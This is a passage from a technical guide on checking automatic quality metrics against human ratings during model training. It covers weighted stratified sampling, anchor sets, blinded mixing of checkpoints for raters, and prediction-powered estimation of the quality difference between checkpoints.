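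A simple random sample from that population has the right range on average but may contain very few outputs of an important kind. If 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 incorrect ones, too few to show how the metric scores them. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the outputs into groups and chooses how many to rate from each. Rating 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs would give a good estimate for both groups.

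Combining the two groups without adjustment would give the wrong overall correlation, because incorrect outputs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population. To correct this, the developer weights each rated output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 90 for a correct one and 10 for an incorrect one, and then calculates r with weighted averages and sums. For the mixed metric in the earlier examples, the correlation would be 0.60 without weights, 0.46 with them, and 0.32 among correct outputs alone.

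Weighting makes the overall estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb calculates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 122, so the 200 ratings estimate an overall average about as precisely as 122 ratings from a simple random sample would. In exchange, the developer has five times as many incorrect outputs to study. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of selection, such as when a sample excludes every page that failed to load.

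The same method works within prompts. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the developer can afford to have three rated. If six are correct, the developer can draw two of the correct answers, with a weight of 3 each, and one of the incorrect answers, with a weight of 2. If all eight are correct, the developer can draw any three, with a weight of 8/3 each. This keeps prompts on which every answer is correct and provides pairs of correct answers to compare. If the answers have no correctness labels, the developer can instead group them into thirds by metric score.

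With 100 prompts and three checkpoints, the design requires 900 rated outputs. At three minutes each, rating them would take 45 hours. Having a second rater score 300 of them to measure reliability would add 15 hours. Rating every output from one of CogEvol's training stages would have taken 800 hours.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes comparisons more precise, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this benefit on six translation data sets. When people rated two systems on different texts instead of the same ones, the variance of the estimated difference between the systems was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the data set.

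### Keeping the raters' standard fixed

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs that people rate and the metric scores again in every round of validation. It makes the earlier check for changes in the raters or the metric routine. Developers should store the outputs and not just the prompts, since a model may not produce the same text twice.

About 100 outputs covering the full range of quality would be enough to detect moderate shifts. If the change in an output's rating between rounds has a standard deviation of one point, the average change over 100 outputs has a standard error of 0.1. The developer would detect a shift of 0.28 points about 80% of the time.

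The anchor outputs should not appear in a reward model's training data or as examples in a judge's instructions, because the metric may then stay accurate on them while failing on other outputs. The developer should also add some new outputs to the set after each round, because early outputs cannot show how the metric handles a style the model learned later.

Anchors can show that raters have changed, but mixing the checkpoints prevents most of the resulting bias. Each rater should see outputs from every checkpoint in one session, in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them or how the metric scored them. A strict rater then lowers the ratings of early and late outputs alike. This avoids the weakness of the prover–verifier pilot, in which people judged successive rounds of training in chronological order.

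Mixing checkpoints of very different quality in one test can make the best ones harder to tell apart. In the speech tests described earlier, listeners found far fewer differences between the top systems when the test also included many weaker ones. A developer who needs to rank the best outputs should therefore hold a second session with only strong outputs and analyse it separately.

The results should include the correlation over all outputs and the correlation among correct outputs, each with a confidence interval, because either correlation can mislead on its own. Readers also need the number of outputs in each group, the weights, and the standard deviations in the sample and the target population, along with the slope and residual spread for each checkpoint.

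### Combining many metric scores with a few human ratings

A validation study can also improve the estimate of quality. Prediction-powered estimation uses a small set of human ratings to remove a metric's bias, and a large set of metric scores to reduce the random error from having few ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi adapted it to compare translation systems, and the same calculation works for comparing two checkpoints.

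Suppose both checkpoints answer 2,100 prompts. People rate both answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts, and the metric scores all the answers. The estimated difference in quality is

human difference on rated prompts + λ × (metric difference on unrated prompts − metric difference on rated prompts)

where λ sets how much influence the metric has. If people rate the later checkpoint 0.30 points higher, the metric favours it by 0.50 on the rated prompts and 0.40 on the others, and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.30 − 0.06, or 0.24. The metric's scores suggest that the rated prompts happened to suit the later checkpoint, so the method lowers the estimate.

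A constant bias in the metric has no effect. If the metric gave every answer from the later checkpoint an extra 0.2 points, both metric differences would rise by 0.2 and the estimate would still be 0.24. More generally, for any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average however biased the metric is, provided that the rated prompts are a random sample. The most precise choice is

λ = slope / (1 + L/U)

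where L and U are the numbers of rated and unrated prompts, and the slope comes from a regression of the human differences on the metric differences.

With that choice and many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences. A developer could therefore get the same precision with 9% fewer human ratings if r is 0.3, 25% fewer if r is 0.5, and 49% fewer if r is 0.7.

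The relevant r is calculated across answers to the same prompt, so a pooled correlation can overstate the saving. In the best-of-n test described earlier, GPT-5's pooled correlation of 0.47 would imply a saving of 22%, but its within-prompt correlation of 0.27 implies only 7%.

Range restriction reduces the saving without biasing the result. If the outputs become more alike and r falls from 0.7 to 0.51, the saving falls from 49% to 26%. Even if r fell to zero, the estimate would be about as good as one from the human ratings alone, so a developer can use the method without knowing why the correlation fell. The method also works if training exploits the metric, because the human ratings of the later checkpoint would not show the false gain.

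Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing small samples from translation data sets with complete human ratings. When they used only the scores of GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true value about 30% of the time. With the prediction-powered method, the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed the intervals more than BLEU did.

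The guarantees are weaker in small samples. Developers have to estimate λ from the same ratings they use for the comparison, which can make the intervals too narrow. In simulations, the standard test could produce too many false alarms when few texts were rated. A permutation test was more reliable, although it requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically. Gao and colleagues also did not model disagreement between raters and tested only translation.

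The method estimates the average difference between two models, so it does not make the metric better at ranking individual outputs. A developer who uses the same metric as a reward still needs the within-prompt correlation, and should draw a new set of prompts for human rating from each checkpoint's target population.
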